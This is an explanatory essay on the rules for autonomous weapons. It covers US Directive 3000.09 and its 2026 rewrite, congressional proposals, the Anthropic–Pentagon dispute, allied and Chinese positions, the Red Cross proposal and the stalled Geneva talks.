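The U.S. Department of Defense requires two rounds of approval for most weapons that select their own targets. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and two of them and a different third official must approve it again before it enters service. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

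The directive requires displays that give operators "transparent feedback on system status". The operators who took over aboard the USS Gettysburg lacked such feedback and did not know that IFF was failing.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is sensible, given what happened to the USS Stark, but it leaves officials to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

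A weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if engineers change its algorithms so much that it falls outside what officials approved, or if commanders want to use it against substantially different targets or in a very different environment. This applies even if the change is an improvement, so a new classifier that made half as many mistakes might need fresh approval before the weapon could be used for its original purpose.

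Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to it and, through 2029, to send the congressional defense committees a yearly account of the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

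Some evidence suggests that practice falls short of policy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, but the directive requires weapons to comply with them.

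### The exemption for supervised defence

Operator-supervised weapons need no senior review if they defend a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select only "materiel" targets. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles fits this description. The exemption closely follows the argument from speed, since it depends on how fast the attack comes and how many attackers there are. It includes no criterion for the weapon's situational awareness. An exempt weapon must still pass the tests and a legal review, and it must allow appropriate human judgment.

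"Materiel" excludes people as targets, but probably not objects with people inside. The directive takes the word from the Pentagon's dictionary, which counts aircraft and ships as materiel. A battery that automatically engaged a piloted jet could therefore qualify if the jet was attacking. But the machine's own label may determine whether the jet is treated as an attacker. In 2003 Patriot software labelled two friendly jets as missiles, so a rule that the weapon fire only at attackers would not have protected them.

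The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts more defensive weapons from senior review than the 2012 version did. The 2012 exemption covered weapons at the base or aboard the ship they were defending. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere else and may rely entirely on other units' sensors. It also added the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An automatic shot at an aircraft that might be friendly is much harder to justify when there is no crew to protect.

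The 2012 version also said that semi-autonomous weapons on drones must not pick new targets if they lose contact with their operators. The 2023 version omits that sentence, so the directive no longer has a specific rule for jamming. A drone designed to pick new targets would still count as autonomous, however, so in most cases it would need senior review.

### Targeting software that is not a weapon

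The directive covers weapon systems, so it largely excludes software that recommends targets for people to approve. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates that people had chosen, which makes them semi-autonomous. Maven, which reportedly recommended the site, carries no weapon. A force can give software a growing role in choosing targets without moving any weapon into a more autonomous category.

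CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. This would subject the most influential part of the process to testing rules, but it could overwhelm reviewers if the definition covered every database and mapping tool that planners use. A narrower rule might cover only software that proposes specific targets, and require developers to test how often its proposals are wrong and how often the people checking them notice.

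### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

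The memorandum holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable and refers repeatedly to the chain of command, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If applied strictly, this standard would be hard to meet for a drone that has lost its radio link, because nobody could monitor or correct it in flight. The update could resolve this by accepting limits set before launch or by excluding such drones.

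The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may learn of a change before the public does.

In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also asked about civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies know when the United States sends autonomous weapons to or through their territory (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). Another question was whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident so that a host country would expel American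 forces. An error rate measured in ordinary tests would not reflect that danger. Gallego requested answers by 26 June, but about a week after sending the letter he told NOTUS that he had received none.

Congress has also tried to write rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while putting the existing review into law. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety requirements in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

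The committee's draft is more specific than the directive about what a weapon must have. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and return it to manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If lawmakers meant supervision during flight, the requirement could exclude a drone that searches for targets without a radio link. NOTUS objects that the draft does not spell out what human judgment would look like. An operator who can stop the weapon still needs enough time, and some evidence besides the machine's label for the target, to know when to stop it.

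The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could show how many wrong labels crews catch before firing. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

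### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

While officials argued over the rules for weapons, an AI company tried to set a stricter rule by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association.

Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar defence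 contractors from working with it.

Anthropic challenged these orders in two courts. One temporarily blocked them on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused to suspend them. According to the Congressional Research Service, that decision undid the earlier ruling. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Anthropic's Claude or any other leading commercial model inside an autonomous weapon.

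The refusal had practical consequences because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" therefore includes them once officials have approved a particular design. Anthropic's stated objection was about reliability, so it could in principle disappear if the models improved enough. It is much narrower than Asaro's, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

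The Pentagon's strongest reply is that elected leaders and commanders should decide how force is used, because they answer to the public for it and a supplier does not. Units in combat also need to know that a company will not switch off their software. NSPM-11 addresses this concern by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Many regard the memo's contract clause as a response to the dispute. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memo in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

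A supplier often knows more than the buyer about how its model fails. Patriot's developers knew that it misclassified tracks, but the warning did not reach the crews. A contract could remove the supplier's power to stop a military operation and still require it to disclose known weaknesses to the people who test and use the weapon.

### The new Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that Hegseth wants to link frontline units with engineers and entrepreneurs so they can adapt quickly and repeatedly, and to give those units more say over spending.

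The team setting up the command said in a 30 November memo that it aims to discuss the necessary legislation with Congress by the end of December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The approved mission, as quoted by Vincent, is about building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange" (making the enemy spend more than you do), and it does not mention human judgment.

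Under the 2023 directive, the new commander would need the same approvals as anyone else. But a rule that restarts senior review after a substantial change to the algorithms is hard to reconcile with fast adaptation. Engineers retrained the AI on Lockheed Martin's F-35 within minutes, for example, but getting three senior officials to sign takes much longer. The update to the directive will have to define which changes are minor. Adding a new enemy radio signal to a list may be minor, but a change that lets a drone attack a new type of vehicle should not be.

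### British, NATO and Chinese formulas

Britain uses a phrase close to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Humans may provide this involvement by setting limits in advance as well as by supervising in real time. Unlike the American directive, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* explicitly opposes weapons that would operate without such involvement.

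NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording is almost the same as in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive repeats. Allies that use similar wording can still reach different decisions, because each decides for itself what is appropriate.

China's position sounds stricter but may restrict autonomous weapons less. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese paper for the Geneva talks in 2022 described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a ban applied only to weapons with all five features, it would cover weapons that hardly any armed force would want and leave out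 most practical autonomous weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

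These statements commit neither country to much. A commander who launches an autonomous drone is involved in the decision, so Bessent's wording is compatible with the directive. The Chinese phrase is stronger. Eight months earlier, at the Geneva talks in March, American negotiators rejected a similar term, "human control", and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute.

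### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed limits that depend much less on what an army considers appropriate. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. For example, the weapons could be limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, and used only where no civilians are present. The ICRC also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the ICRC issued during the November conference in Geneva, warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

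Limits on time and area reinforce each other. The area in which a moving target might be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it:

area = π × (speed × time)²

For the scattered tanks in the earlier example, the area was about 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes, but it would be only about 3 after two minutes. A commander can check the smaller area for farms and ambulances before sending a weapon, and little is likely to change there in two minutes.

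The difference between the formulas is clearest when they are applied to particular weapons. The table compares a ship's gun, which an officer has set to fire automatically at missiles, with a drone that hunts soldiers in a field after losing its radio link.

| Rule | Ship's gun against missiles | Drone hunting soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review, or with a waiver |
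| British policy | Allowed if the officer's decision is enough involvement | Depends on whether the decision to launch is enough |
| Chinese paper of 2022 | Allowed | Apparently banned only if it is also indiscriminate and evolves beyond expectations |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed within limits | Banned, because it targets people |

Better sensors would not change any entry in the Red Cross row. A drone that recognised soldiers perfectly would still be banned. Better sensors could, however, help a commander comply with the limits, for instance by showing that an area is empty of civilians.

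### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts had until the review conference of November 2026 to prepare recommendations. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the group's March session.

The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November, states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate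 to negotiate binding rules. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and may recommend whether the document should have legal force, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots responded that the delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology.

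Because the convention works by consensus, any state can block a binding protocol again. Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside it, as other states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could influence countries that stayed out, but it would not bind the United States or Russia. For at least the next two years, the practical limits on autonomous weapons will come mostly from the general law of war and national policies that governments can rewrite.

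### Whether "appropriate" means anything

Critics argue that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to constrain anyone, because an officer who approves a target after a glance can claim to have judged it. The Lieber Institute cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed people as possible targets in Gaza. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, and about 10 percent of the names were reportedly wrong. The Israeli rules differed from American ones, but the word "appropriate" does not rule out a 20-second review.

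U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One defense of this wording is that the law often uses flexible words, such as "reasonable", because nobody can foresee every case. A fixed minimum of one minute for human review would be far too long for a ship under missile attack and far too short for a strike on a building that planners have had on file for years. The directive also imposes firmer duties, including realistic testing and limits on time and area.

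This reply is a good defence of having different standards for different weapons, but a weaker one of leaving them unwritten. Courts make "reasonable" more precise by deciding cases in public, whereas the Pentagon decides in private what is appropriate. The Pentagon could set separate minimum standards for defence against missiles, attacks on vehicles and attacks on buildings, and publish at least their general form. The Lieber Institute article proposes something similar, with minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could help by writing into law that people are central to decisions to use force.

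### Whether fixed human control would lose battles

American negotiators argue that a fixed standard of human control would hold back their forces against enemies who ignore it. They would be right in some cases if the standard required a person to approve every shot. In the earlier example, an operator who needs 15 seconds for each approval can approve shots at only four missiles, and the fifth gets through. A drone that needed approval would also be useless once the enemy jammed its link.

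Few of the proposals require a person to approve every shot. The standard that many states supported in March calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which could include setting a gun to automatic during a raid. Limits on target type and area also add no delay once an attack has begun, because people set them beforehand. A treaty could exempt close defence against missiles and drones, much as the American directive does, and so keep most of the speed advantage.

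The disadvantage is more serious for attacks on the ground. A force that accepted the Red Cross ban on targeting people would have to give up drones that hunt soldiers through jamming, while its enemy might keep them. Cheating would also be hard for inspectors to detect, since the same drone can wait for an operator or attack by itself depending on its software. States that support a ban have to accept that risk or reduce it, for example by requiring weapons to keep records that investigators can examine after an attack. But an attack drone would have to transmit its records before impact, and the enemy may be jamming the link.
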